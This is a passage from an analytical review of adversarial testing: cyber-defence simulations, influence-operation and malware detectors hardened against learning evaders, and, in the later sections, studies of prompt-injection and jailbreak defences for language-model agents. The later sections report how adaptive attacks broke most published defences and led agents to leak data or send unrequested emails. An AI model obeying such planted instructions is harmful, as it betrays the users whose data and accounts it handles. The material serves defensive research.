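A related quirk misled Rice and colleagues themselves. Actions in CAGE 4 take time, with five steps needed to restore a machine. If an agent receives a new order while it is busy, the simulation ignores the order without reporting an error, but still applies the penalty for restoring if that was the order. KEEP and H-MARL both wait until their agents are free, but the researchers' own overseer, a scripted supervisor that watched the network and told the defenders' agents which machines to restore, gave orders without waiting.

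At first, the supervisor recovered 49% of the loss that Wrecker had added for KEEP but only 14% for H-MARL, because H-MARL's agents were busy more often. When the supervisor waited for free agents, it recovered 67% for KEEP and 59% for H-MARL.

The same rule applies to intruders, though they aren't penalized. Rice and colleagues point out that a learned intruder that didn't check whether it was still busy would lose many of its orders. This might partly explain why the ordinary learned attacker did so poorly on CAGE 4, but neither group tested that explanation.

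### Double oracle on simulated networks

None of these defenders had trained against an attacker that learned. Double oracle would give them such opponents. It repeatedly adds each side's best response to a growing list of strategies, and researchers have applied it to network defence for several years. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* (2019) combined it with reinforcement learning for defenders that keep changing a system's configuration so that an attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date.

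The main obstacle is the amount of training required, since every round needs new players. Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, added extra rewards during training to speed up the search for best responses. They also used several competing learning methods to find each response. Using several methods makes the test stricter because one may find an attack that another misses, as the results in *TRIDENT* illustrate.

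Large networks are also difficult because a player may act on many machines at once, so the number of combinations grows very quickly. *CyGym* (2025) introduced a simulation for such games and a version of double oracle that searches through the combinations using a learned estimate of each action's value. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2026) extended this approach to networks of up to 10,000 machines. At each step, a small additional neural network picks the few machines that seem to matter most (four in a network of 10,000), and the players consider actions only on those.

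On a network of 1,000 machines, the players' average score per machine was 0.14 with this method and 0.07 with the earlier one, though each result comes from only two training runs. The implications for defence are unclear, because a higher average for the two players doesn't show that the defender has become harder to beat. The paper defines a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so their scores should always average zero. The experiments must therefore have scored the game differently.

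Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, do report exploitability. They define it as the most that either side could gain by switching to another strategy, as a fraction of the range of possible payoffs. This version also works when one side's gain isn't exactly the other's loss. Suppose the defender plays strategy $i$ with probability $p_i$, the attacker plays strategy $j$ with probability $q_j$, and this pair of strategies pays them $D_{ij}$ and $A_{ij}$. The defender's best possible gain from switching is

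$$g_D = \max_i \Bigl(\sum_j D_{ij}\,q_j\Bigr) - \sum_{i,j} p_i\,D_{ij}\,q_j.$$

The first term is the score of the defender's best single strategy against the attacker's mix, and the second is the score of the defender's current mix. The same calculation with the attacker's payoffs gives the attacker's gain, $g_A$. The exploitability is the larger of the two gains, and both are zero at an exact equilibrium.

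Filling in the payoff tables is expensive, because each entry requires many simulated games. But checking for a profitable switch doesn't require every entry. The defender's options need testing only against the strategies the attacker actually uses, and the attacker's only against those the defender uses. With $n_D$ and $n_A$ strategies on the two lists, of which the equilibrium uses $s_D$ and $s_A$, the number of entries needed is

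$$n_D s_A + n_A s_D - s_D s_A.$$

If each side has 21 strategies and the equilibrium uses two on each side, 80 of the 441 payoff entries involve at least one equilibrium strategy. If the equilibrium uses 12 on each side, 360 entries do, and skipping the rest saves little simulation. Lanier and colleagues' method simulates the entries that seem most likely to affect the equilibrium and predicts the others from past results.

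The tests used artificial games in which exploitability could be calculated exactly. Every method in the table ran for twelve rounds of double oracle.

| Method | Simulated games | Exploitability, simple game | Exploitability, Colonel Blotto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries chosen at random | 256 | 0.113 | 0.293 |
| Lanier and colleagues' method | 256 | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| Every entry | 784 | 0.036 | 0.045 |

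Simulating every entry gave a better result in Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide soldiers between several battlefields. In the simple game, the difference could have been due to chance. The new method reached an exploitability of 2% to 8% of the payoff range with a third of the simulated games.

Neither game involves a computer network. Lanier and colleagues also tested the method in CyGym and in a new game, in which the attacker hides instructions in text to take over language-model agents and the defender audits, resets or isolates them. In both, the method reached the lowest exploitability with the fewest simulations. But each side could switch only to strategies on a fixed list, with six per side in CyGym and seven in the new game.

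An exploitability of zero on such a list would mean only that no attacker on the list can do better. KEEP would have looked safe on a list of just the standard script and the eight mild variants, where it never scored below −206, but adding Wrecker would have shown that it wasn't. A stronger test would be to freeze a defender trained by double oracle, train a new planner against it, and compare the planner's damage with that of a harsh script that had never trained against any defender.

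## Influence-operation and malware detectors retrained against evaders that learn

Defenders that trained against learning opponents can also be tested against fresh attackers. In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) ran this test on detectors of state-backed influence operations. Research on malware detectors uses a different test, in which the attacker gains tools that the defender never trained against.

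### Simulated propagandists

Twitter used to publish archives of accounts it had removed for taking part in state-backed campaigns. Tian and Rizoiu used 20 of these campaigns, released between October 2018 and February 2021. They trained on 12 and kept 8 for testing. Some of the test campaigns came from states that also appear in the training data, such as Russia and Iran, and others came from new states, such as Saudi Arabia. For comparison, they added ordinary accounts that posted about the same topics and were about as active.

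Archived accounts can't react to a detector, so the researchers built simulated accounts, or agents, that can. Each agent chooses which emotion to express in its next post, whether to write something or retweet, and how long to wait, from ten seconds to a day. A text generator that doesn't learn during the experiment then writes the post.

The detector reads an account's history one post at a time. After each post, it can wait for more, flag the account as propaganda or pass it as ordinary. If it hasn't flagged the account by the end of the history, the account passes. In training, the detector gains one point for a correct verdict, loses one for a false alarm and two for a missed propagandist, and receives a small penalty each time it waits.

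The agents had three starting points. Clones imitated the archived accounts. Engagement-trained agents were clones that had also learned to write posts that a separate prediction model rated likely to draw reactions. Evasion-trained agents were clones that had practised getting past a fixed detector. From each starting point, Tian and Rizoiu trained one agent to evade detection, one to draw reactions and one to do both. Each of these nine agents and its own detector took turns learning, and both sometimes faced older versions of each other. The method had no equilibrium calculation like PSRO's and no exploiters like the AlphaStar league's. In a tenth game, the detector learned against a clone that never changed.

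The researchers played all ten agents against all ten detectors and ranked the agents by how often the detectors missed them. They then trained a new detector on the whole population, starting with the agent that was easiest to detect. They introduced the next agent when the detector's error rates were low enough or a time limit ran out, and the detector practised most against the agents it was currently missing.

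### Results by training method

The study scores detectors by F1. For one class of account, F1 combines precision $P$, the share of accounts given a label that deserve it, with recall $R$, the share of accounts deserving the label that get it:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Tian and Rizoiu average the F1 scores for propaganda and ordinary accounts. Half the accounts in each test are propaganda, so a detector that guesses at random scores about 0.50 and one that labels every account ordinary scores 0.33. The last row of the table shows IOHunter, which also uses the connections between accounts and is the best of six published detectors in the comparison.

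| Detector's training | Familiar campaigns | Unseen actors | Clones that adapted | Engagement-trained agents | Evasion-trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archives, 12 campaigns | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Co-training with clones | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Co-training with engagement-trained agents | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Co-training with evasion-trained agents | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
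| Population, hard to easy | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Population, random order | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Population, easy to hard | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| IOHunter | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.60 |

The score of the detector trained only on archives fell by 0.28 when it moved from familiar campaigns to unseen actors. That drop is due entirely to novelty, since nobody in the archives was responding to this detector. Against the evasion-trained agents, it did worse than a detector that passes everybody.

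Co-training helped mainly against the kind of agent the detector had trained with. Training with clones raised the score against clones from 0.47 to 0.75, but it raised the score against evasion-trained agents only from 0.28 to 0.31. None of the three co-trained detectors did much better on unseen actors than the one trained on archives.

Training with the population raised the detector's score on unseen actors to 0.81 when the easiest agents came first. When the hardest came first, the score was 0.67, the same as co-training with evasion-trained agents alone.

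For the detectors trained on the population, the column for unseen actors measures transfer, but the three right-hand columns don't, because these detectors had already trained against those agents. On unseen actors, the easy-to-hard detector scored only 0.10 lower than on familiar campaigns. But IOHunter came within 0.02 of that detector's score without any simulated opponents, a gap smaller than the typical variation of about 0.03 between training runs. Knowing how accounts are connected may therefore help about as much on real accounts from new actors as training against a population of evaders, though nobody tried combining the two.

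The easy-to-hard detector also did better on accounts run by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. With both detectors set to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary accounts, the archive-trained detector caught 42% of the GRU accounts and the easy-to-hard detector caught 73%. Only 14% of the GRU accounts' tweets were retweets, compared with 38% for the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation behind the largest Russian campaign in the training data.

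Tian and Rizoiu had developed a measure of how differently two groups of accounts behave, which could help a platform decide which new groups to test first. Across 18 pairs of groups, detectors tended to do worse when the training and test groups were further apart (a rank correlation of −0.58). But the GRU measured closest to the Internet Research Agency, so a platform relying on the measure would have had little warning that the archive-trained detector would miss most GRU accounts.

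### New evaders against frozen detectors

For the fresh-attacker test, Tian and Rizoiu froze four of the detectors and trained new evaders against each, from all three starting points, for 100 training iterations. The table shows the share of the original agents, and then of the new evaders, that each detector missed.

| Detector's training | Clones | Engagement-trained | Evasion-trained | Worst case |
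|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archives, 12 campaigns | 41% → 78% | 28% → 52% | 46% → 81% | 81% |
| Co-training with evasion-trained agents | 33% → 64% | 24% → 41% | 19% → 31% | 64% |
| Population, random order | 22% → 37% | 17% → 26% | 21% → 34% | 37% |
| Population, easy to hard | 15% → 23% | 12% → 18% | 16% → 22% | 23% |

The original agents were new to the archive-trained detector but had adapted to other detectors, so the further rise of 24 to 37 points is an adaptation loss. The easy-to-hard detector had trained against the original agents, so its rise of 6 to 8 points includes the effects of both the new evaders' novelty and their adaptation, but is still far smaller.

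The choice of attacker could have changed which detector ranked higher. The co-trained detector missed 31% of new evasion-trained evaders, and the random-order detector missed 34%. A developer who ran only that test would have preferred the co-trained detector, even though it missed 64% of the evaders that started as clones.

The 23% is a lower bound on what an evader could achieve. An attacker can improve suddenly after a long stall, as the original Go attacker did, so 100 iterations may be too few. The new evaders also had the same starting points as the training population and made the same three choices for each post, so the test provides little evidence about an operator who changes something else, such as how the accounts coordinate.

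Stopping training at a fixed time may also miss an evader's best result. Against the random-order detector, evaders from two starting points exceeded a 50% miss rate on the accounts used to monitor training, but reached only 37% and 34% on the final test. Against the easy-to-hard detector, no evader exceeded 50% on the monitoring accounts or the final test.

The miss rates don't fit well with the F1 scores. The archive-trained detector missed 46% of the evasion-trained agents and raised false alarms on 12% of ordinary accounts. Those rates would give an F1 of about 0.70, but the reported score is 0.28. Even a detector that caught none of the agents would score 0.31 at the same false-alarm rate. The two tests may have used different thresholds or different mixtures of agents. The four training methods rank in nearly the same order on both measures, so I would trust the ranking more than the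 size of the gaps.

### Why agents that sought attention were easier to catch

Propagandists want to reach an audience as well as avoid detection. When Tian and Rizoiu rewarded agents only for drawing reactions, the agents became easier for a fixed detector to recognise, and its score rose from 0.73 to 0.92 over their training.

The agent that gained the most predicted reactions retweeted about once a minute and chose strongly emotional content. The original clone waited about ten minutes between retweets and chose milder content. Fast, emotional retweeting attracts attention, but the detector had learned to flag it because it is common in the archives, which contain only campaigns that Twitter caught.

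The explanation doesn't fit every agent equally well. The engagement-trained agent, which learned this style of retweeting, had a survival rate 2 percentage points higher than the original clone's. The other two agents that sought only reactions gained far fewer of them, yet their survival rates fell by 11 and 5 points.

Agents rewarded for evasion changed in the opposite direction. The one that began with evasion training waited longer between posts and retweeted less, much like an ordinary user. The fixed detector took an average of 9.1 steps to reach a decision about it, compared with 3.2 for the clone, and the agent's survival was 32 points higher. An agent from the same starting point that was rewarded for both evasion and reactions drew more reactions and kept 29 of those 32 points. An operator may therefore be able to reach an audience without behaving like the archived campaigns,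 and a detector trained only on those campaigns has few examples of such an operator to learn from.

All the evaders were simulated, and a model predicted the reactions they drew. The real posts date from 2021 or earlier, before operators could use today's language models, and the researchers kept only campaigns with mostly English posts. False alarms would matter much more on a real platform than in tests where half the accounts are propaganda. The easy-to-hard detector missed 15% of adaptive agents and flagged 10% of ordinary accounts. If one account in 1,000 belonged to a campaign, the detector would raise more than 100 false alarms for every propagandist it caught.

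Newer detectors, which use language models to judge accounts, are also vulnerable. *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (2026) describes two attacks that reduced the accuracy of these detectors by up to 48%. A system that combines several language models kept 86% accuracy under adaptive attacks.

### Hardening a commercial antivirus model

A malware author can change a program to avoid detection, but the program still has to work. Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, used this restriction to harden a machine-learning model from a widely used commercial antivirus. The model's input is a report of what the program did while running on an isolated computer, such as which files it opened and which commands it ran, rather than the program itself.

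The attacker was a reinforcement-learning agent that edited these reports. It could add entries and replace most existing ones, but it couldn't remove any, and it could only make changes that a working program could reproduce. If it renamed a file, it had to use the new name throughout the report. The researchers allowed 1,000 edits per report in one test and 2,000 in another, which is generous because an average report has about 1,000 entries.

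Hardening took 15 rounds. In each, the researchers trained a new attacker from scratch, added the edited reports to the model's training data and retrained the model. They didn't reuse earlier attackers because these often failed against the retrained model. After the last round, they tested the model against a fresh attacker on reports that neither had seen.

The table gives attack success rates for two versions of the model, one that separates malware from harmless programs and one that identifies which family the malware belongs to.

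| Model's training | Malware or harmless, 1,000 edits | Malware or harmless, 2,000 edits | Malware family, 1,000 edits | Malware family, 2,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8% | 80.2% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Gradient-based hardening | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Hardening with the learning attacker | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Accuracy on unedited reports stayed at about 99% after hardening with the learning attacker. Gradient-based hardening, the standard method for image classifiers, achieved almost nothing. It calculates which small changes to the model's numerical input would increase its error fastest, but many of those changes don't correspond to any working program, so the model was trained against many attacks that nobody could carry out.

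None of the Go defences held up this well. Part of the reason may be that the attacker could not change some of the evidence in a malware report. It could add to the list of system functions a program used but could not replace any entry. After hardening, the model that identifies malware families relied on this list more than on any other part of the report. A Go attacker leaves no comparable evidence that the defender can learn to rely on, so a limited set of legal moves doesn't by itself make a defender robust.

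### A guarantee for a stated set of edits

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also offer a theoretical guarantee. Give the attacker a reward of 1 if it evades the model and 0 if it doesn't, so that its average reward equals its success rate. For a set of permitted edits $C$, the model is robust with probability $p$ if

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi(C)} \Pr(\pi \text{ evades the model}) = 1-p,$$

where $\Pi(C)$ contains every strategy that uses only edits in $C$. The result holds for any model and any set of edits that keep the program working.

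However, it is close to a definition of robustness and doesn't give the value of $p$. The maximum is over every possible strategy, but the researchers could train only a few attackers, so a success rate of 1.6% shows only that $p$ is at most 98.4%.

The guarantee also doesn't cover edits outside $C$. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues left out attackers who rewrite a program's source code and could remove behaviour from the report that way. They also note that training against one type of change can make a model more vulnerable to others. The malware came from only three families, and it ran without a network connection, which may have kept some of its behaviour out of the reports.

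The researchers edited reports instead of building and running new malware, although they checked by hand that such edits were possible in a few real programs. They estimate that a full training session with real programs would have taken about seven years on their equipment, compared with 45 hours with edited reports. Being able to train on edited reports gives the defender an advantage, because the defender needs only reports that a working program could have produced, while an attacker eventually has to produce the program itself.

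### How much random edits achieve

An attacker can succeed often because it has learned a good strategy or because almost any edits would work. The antivirus study didn't test random edits, so its results don't show which explanation applies.

In their survey of security research, McFadden and colleagues rebuilt the attack with public data and a different detector, then compared trained attackers with one that chose its edits at random. The trained attackers could do better, but random edits alone achieved much of the overall performance. Access to the detector's internal state didn't reliably make a trained attacker stronger.

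*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference for Android malware. The attacker alters malicious apps by adding harmless code from ordinary ones. It first trains against a stand-in detector, then can submit each altered app to the target detector up to 20 times, and is told only whether the app was judged malicious or harmless. The target detectors had caught every test sample in its original form.

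When the stand-in and the target were of the same type, random edits got 62.6% of the malware past the target, and the trained attacker got 96.6% past. If the random attacker counts as an unseen script, the average novelty loss is about 63 points and the adaptation loss is at least 34 points.

The averages combine very different results for the seven detectors. Against DRMD, a detector trained by reinforcement learning, random edits succeeded 16.8% of the time and the trained attacker 90.2%. A test with only random edits would have made DRMD look far safer than the other detectors, but the trained attacker beat it almost as often as it beat them.

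The study also compared replaying a trained attacker's saved attacks with letting the attacker respond to the target. McFadden and colleagues had the attacker alter malware until it evaded the stand-in, then submitted it to the target without further changes, and 59.4% got through. When the attacker could keep editing after each of the target's verdicts, 96.6% did. Across all 1,764 combinations of stand-in and target, including those of different types, the rates were 43.3% and 78.8%. Replaying a strong attacker's recorded attacks is therefore a much weaker test than facing the attacker itself.

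### When the attacker gains new edits

McFadden and colleagues then hardened the Android detectors in two ways, each with 15 rounds of attack and retraining. One used a learning attacker, and the other used a greedy attacker, which doesn't learn across samples and picks edits by how much each would lower the detector's malware score. In these tests, both attackers had full access to the detector, including its confidence scores.

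| Detectors hardened against | Success of learning attacker | Success of greedy attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Learning attacker | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| Greedy attacker | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Training against the learning attacker protected the detectors from both attackers, on average. Training against the greedy attacker protected them only partially from that attacker and much less from the learning one. The researchers attribute the difference to variety in the attacks. The greedy attacker reuses a small group of edits, while the learning attacker tries many combinations as it improves, and the detectors trained on all the successful ones. The HCC detector was an exception, because it still lost to the greedy attacker 51.2% of the time after training against the learning attacker.

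The hardening lowered the detectors' average F1 on unaltered apps from 0.80 to 0.75 in the first month of testing, but over three years the hardened detectors did slightly better than the originals.

The attacker also needed more and more training to keep finding new evasions. With a fixed training budget, it almost stopped finding them after five rounds, which could have been mistaken for successful retraining of the detector. When the researchers doubled the budget every five rounds, the attacker kept finding new evasions through all 15.

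In all of these tests, the attacker and defender could use the same edits. McFadden and colleagues then hardened the detectors with only half of those edits. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but its success rate rose to 91.3% as the researchers gave it access to the rest. The extra edits were also harmless code from ordinary apps, so the attacker didn't need a new technique. Most of the robustness applied only to the edits the detectors had trained against.

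A detector can be made robust against a bounded set of edits, but the defender has to choose the right set. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) calls this set $M$ and writes $P \leq_M P'$ when the transformations in $M$ can turn program $P$ into program $P'$. The study selects 40 features that are difficult to change without a program's source code. Some criminals buy malware and may never have its source code, but the original author does, so the same detector may be robust against the buyer and vulnerable to the author.

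A proof can sometimes replace the search for attacks, as long as the attacks stay within a set limit. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) uses a detector that judges many pieces of a file separately and takes a vote. Inserted content of limited size can affect only a limited number of votes, so if the majority is large enough, no insertion within the limit can change the verdict, even one that nobody has thought of. But the share of files with a correct, guaranteed verdict falls to zero once the inserted patch reaches half the size of the original file.

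Defenders can also keep detectors resistant to evasion over time by including adversarial training in each update. McFadden and colleagues updated hardened detectors every month with newly labelled apps, which helped them recognise new malware but raised the attacker's average success rate from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding a round of adversarial training to each update kept the success rate at 0.6%, with almost the same accuracy on unaltered apps as ordinary updates.

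But these attackers had stopped learning before the updates began. Against the hardened detectors without updates, they succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 9.9% for the learning attacker in the earlier test. The comparison is rough because the time periods and averages differ, but it suggests that the 0.6% would also be higher against an attacker that could respond to each update. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments on image classifiers in which attackers who adjusted their methods during an attack could get past defences with fixed rules for spotting suspicious queries. The paper concludes that such defences must also adapt during the attack.

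## Prompt-injection and jailbreak defences under fixed and adaptive tests

Attackers can change the text they send to a language model without having to keep a program working, as they must when they disguise malware. Developers can't list all the possible attacks in advance, so they train and test their defences on a sample of them.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks from indirect prompt injections by who is attacking. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who may want instructions for making a weapon. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim of someone who planted instructions in an email, web page or other text that the model reads.

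Injection is most dangerous for agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or a browser. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise unread emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward the rest to a stranger. The agent receives the request and the emails as one text, and current models don't reliably separate instructions they should follow from data they should only read.

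Developers can defend a model in four main ways. They can add instructions to the prompt, such as a warning to ignore commands in retrieved text. They can train the model further on examples of attacks and safe responses. They can add a filter, a separate program (often a small language model) that blocks suspicious inputs or outputs. Or they can design the system so that the model can't take certain actions, whatever it reads.

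### Eight defences, then twelve

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences: three filters, four changes to the agent's input and one form of further training. They used 100 test cases and two agents built on small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. In half the cases, the planted text contained instructions to take a directly harmful action, such as making a payment. In the other half, it contained instructions to steal data.

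The attacker used gradient-based search, which uses a model's internal settings to calculate which changes to a text are likely to help. The attack succeeded more than half the time against every defence. The Llama3 agent had followed only 9% of ordinary injections with no defence.

Zhan and colleagues also tested two defences with an extra set of attacks, which they had optimised against the undefended agent. One defence filters out improbable text, and the other has a model paraphrase retrieved text before the agent reads it. The extra attacks were strong but took no account of either defence, so comparing them with attacks fitted to each defence isolates how much protection is lost when the attacker adapts.

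| Defence | Agent | Attack fitted to undefended agent | Attack fitted to defence | Adaptation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable-text filter | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% | 52 points |
| Improbable-text filter | Llama3-8B | 22% | 61% | 39 points |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% | 26 points |
| Paraphrasing | Llama3-8B | 8% | 54% | 46 points |

The attacker had full access to the agent and the defence, which few real attackers would have. Zhan and colleagues also tested each defence alone and didn't measure its effect on ordinary tasks.

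Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences, most of which had reported near-zero attack success rates. Three rely on instructions, three on further training, four on filters, and two on a secret the attacker supposedly doesn't know. The researchers chose from four families of attack: gradient-based search, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model proposes and improves candidate texts, and human testers. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed test, which the language-model search raised to 96%.

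The table shows results for seven of the defences protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacks use 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks, and the search could query the target up to 800 times per scenario.

| Defence | Kind | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Instructions | 75% | 28% | 99% |
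| Prompt sandwiching | Instructions | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | Secret | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 39% | 0% | 71% |

PIGuard gave the most protection, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without a defence. The two defences that use instructions had little effect on ordinary tasks but gave almost no protection.

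The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so the fixed test couldn't show whether the defences helped. The adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time against the undefended model and between 47% and 81% of the time with defences. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search budget would raise these figures.

People did better than the search. The researchers held a competition with $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people because it counts hundreds of participants as one attacker, but the best individual who tried all 29 scenarios still succeeded in 75%.

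*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that defences that did well on fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. Some of this gap comes from the choice of cases, because the fixed test used 420 cases and the adaptive test used only 40, which were chosen because they were vulnerable.

### More tries or better tries

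An adaptive attacker usually gets many attempts, while a fixed test often allows one. The adaptive attacker's higher success rate may therefore reflect the extra attempts as much as the adaptation. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) reports experiments that help separate the two effects.

The study uses 21 scenarios in which a language model has a job and a rule to keep. For example, a coding assistant must not reveal a previous user's password, and an assistant that reviews papers must not accept a particular paper. Another language model attacks it for up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembers every earlier attempt and reply, but the defender remembers none of them. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, for a total of 945 contests.

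| Defender | Success in first round | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

(In their ICML conference abstract, Jain and colleagues gave slightly higher 15-round figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%.) The success rate was still rising when the contests ended.

These figures alone are weak evidence of adaptation. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attacker learns nothing, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

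$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 1\%$ and $n = 15$, that is 14%, not far below Gemini's 16.8%.

A smaller experiment gives much better evidence. Jain and colleagues compared attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies with attackers that couldn't, giving both 15 attempts in three scenarios. The attackers with a memory won 13 of 36 contests, and those without won none. There were too few contests to estimate the success rate precisely, but repeated attempts alone are very unlikely to explain such a large difference.

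The successful attacks were also closely fitted to their targets. When replayed, they worked again 67% of the time against the same model but only 12% against the other two. The models had different weaknesses. In larger follow-up tests of the password scenario, Opus failed in 30 of 60 contests and Gemini in 3. In the paper-review scenario, Opus never failed and Gemini failed in 26 of 60. A set of attacks collected from one model can therefore make another look much safer than it is.

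The choice of attacker mattered as well. Opus won 17% of its contests as the attacker, while GPT-5.4 won 5%.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports a larger gap for agents that use a web browser. On 1,024 tasks, the original injections succeeded between 0.5% and 4% of the time against seven models. An attacker with up to 64 attempts to revise them succeeded on 31% of tasks against Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% against the other five.

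By the same formula, persistence can't explain the result for GPT-5.5. The original injections succeeded 0.49% of the time, so 64 equally good attempts would succeed on at most 27% of tasks. The figure is lower if some tasks are easier than others, because the extra successes fall on the same easy tasks. For Sonnet 5, whose starting rate was 2.05%, the limit is 73%. The measured 31% is well below that, so the calculation doesn't show whether adaptation helped against Sonnet 5.

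### Google's retraining of Gemini

The defences in these studies mostly came from research papers, but companies that deploy language models can continually attack their own systems and retrain them on what they find. Shi and colleagues describe how Google DeepMind did this for Gemini using automated red-teaming, in which programs search for attacks.

The attack programs tried to make Gemini send private information, such as a passport number, to an attacker. They had to find one text that worked across many unseen conversations. Against Gemini 2.0 with no defences, at least one program succeeded more than 70% of the time in every setting, and a very effective attack cost less than $10 to find.

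The researchers then generated thousands of varied attacks, paired them with safe responses and used them to train Gemini 2.5. They included email attacks in the training data but kept calendar attacks for testing. They then ran three search programs from scratch against the new model. Tree search and actor-critic search write attacks in ordinary language, while beam search looks for random-looking strings.

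| Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Collected attacks fitted to Gemini 2.0 | 92% | 18% |
| Email, new tree search | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, new actor-critic search | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, new beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, new tree search | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, new actor-critic search | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, new beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

The success rate of old attacks fell sharply, from 92% to 18%, and those attacks used tools that were absent from the training data. But a new tree search attack through the calendar still succeeded 94.6% of the time. The difference of about 77 points is only a rough estimate of the adaptation loss, because the old attacks covered five tools and many texts, while the 94.6% comes from the single best text for one task.

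Retraining had by far its largest effect on beam search. With that program alone, Google would have found Gemini 2.5 almost immune.

Shi and colleagues found no noticeable loss of general ability from the retraining, and an early version of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other leading models on a public leaderboard. These results are useful evidence about overall quality, but they provide little evidence about false alarms, because a model could do well on a leaderboard and still ignore legitimate instructions in a shared document.

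On the retrained model, adding a warning not to reveal private information reduced the success rate of tree-search attacks through the calendar from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, the rate on Gemini 2.0 was 10.8%, so most of the protection came from the warning and retraining added a little more. The warning also has a drawback, because users sometimes want an agent to share private information with someone they trust. Shi and colleagues suspect that the warning is too closely tailored to these simple tests and may fail in more complicated ones.

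The adaptive searches didn't always find the strongest attack. In 8 of 24 pairings of a defence and a search program on Gemini 2.0, attacks fitted to the undefended model beat those fitted to the defended one, probably because the searches had received too little useful feedback. *RAISED* (2026) presents another defence based on training. In most of its tests, an adaptive attacker's reward stayed at zero, so the attacker had nothing to learn from. The researchers didn't count this as evidence of robustness and limited their claims to fixed attacks.

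### OpenAI's continually retrained browsing agent

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a faster cycle of attack and repair for the agent in its Atlas browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to find injections. Before settling on an attack, this model can test it in a simulation and read the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders. OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacks that currently succeed and uses records of the attacks to improve other safeguards.

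The attacker found strategies that OpenAI's human testers had not found and that did not appear in outside reports. Some led the agent to carry out harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. By December 2025, OpenAI had given all Atlas users a newly trained version of the agent.

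This is a form of co-training, but how much it helped is unknown because OpenAI doesn't publish the attack success rate before and after retraining, or how often the updated agent ignores legitimate instructions. As in Go, the informative test would be to train a new attacker against the updated agent.

OpenAI says that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. It also advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites unless the task requires an account.

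### Anthropic's classifiers

The best evidence that training on scripted attacks can transfer to human attackers comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes filters that check the inputs and outputs of Claude models. Developers write a constitution, which lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Claude then generates many example prompts and responses of each kind, including translations and imitations of known jailbreaks, and the filters train on these.

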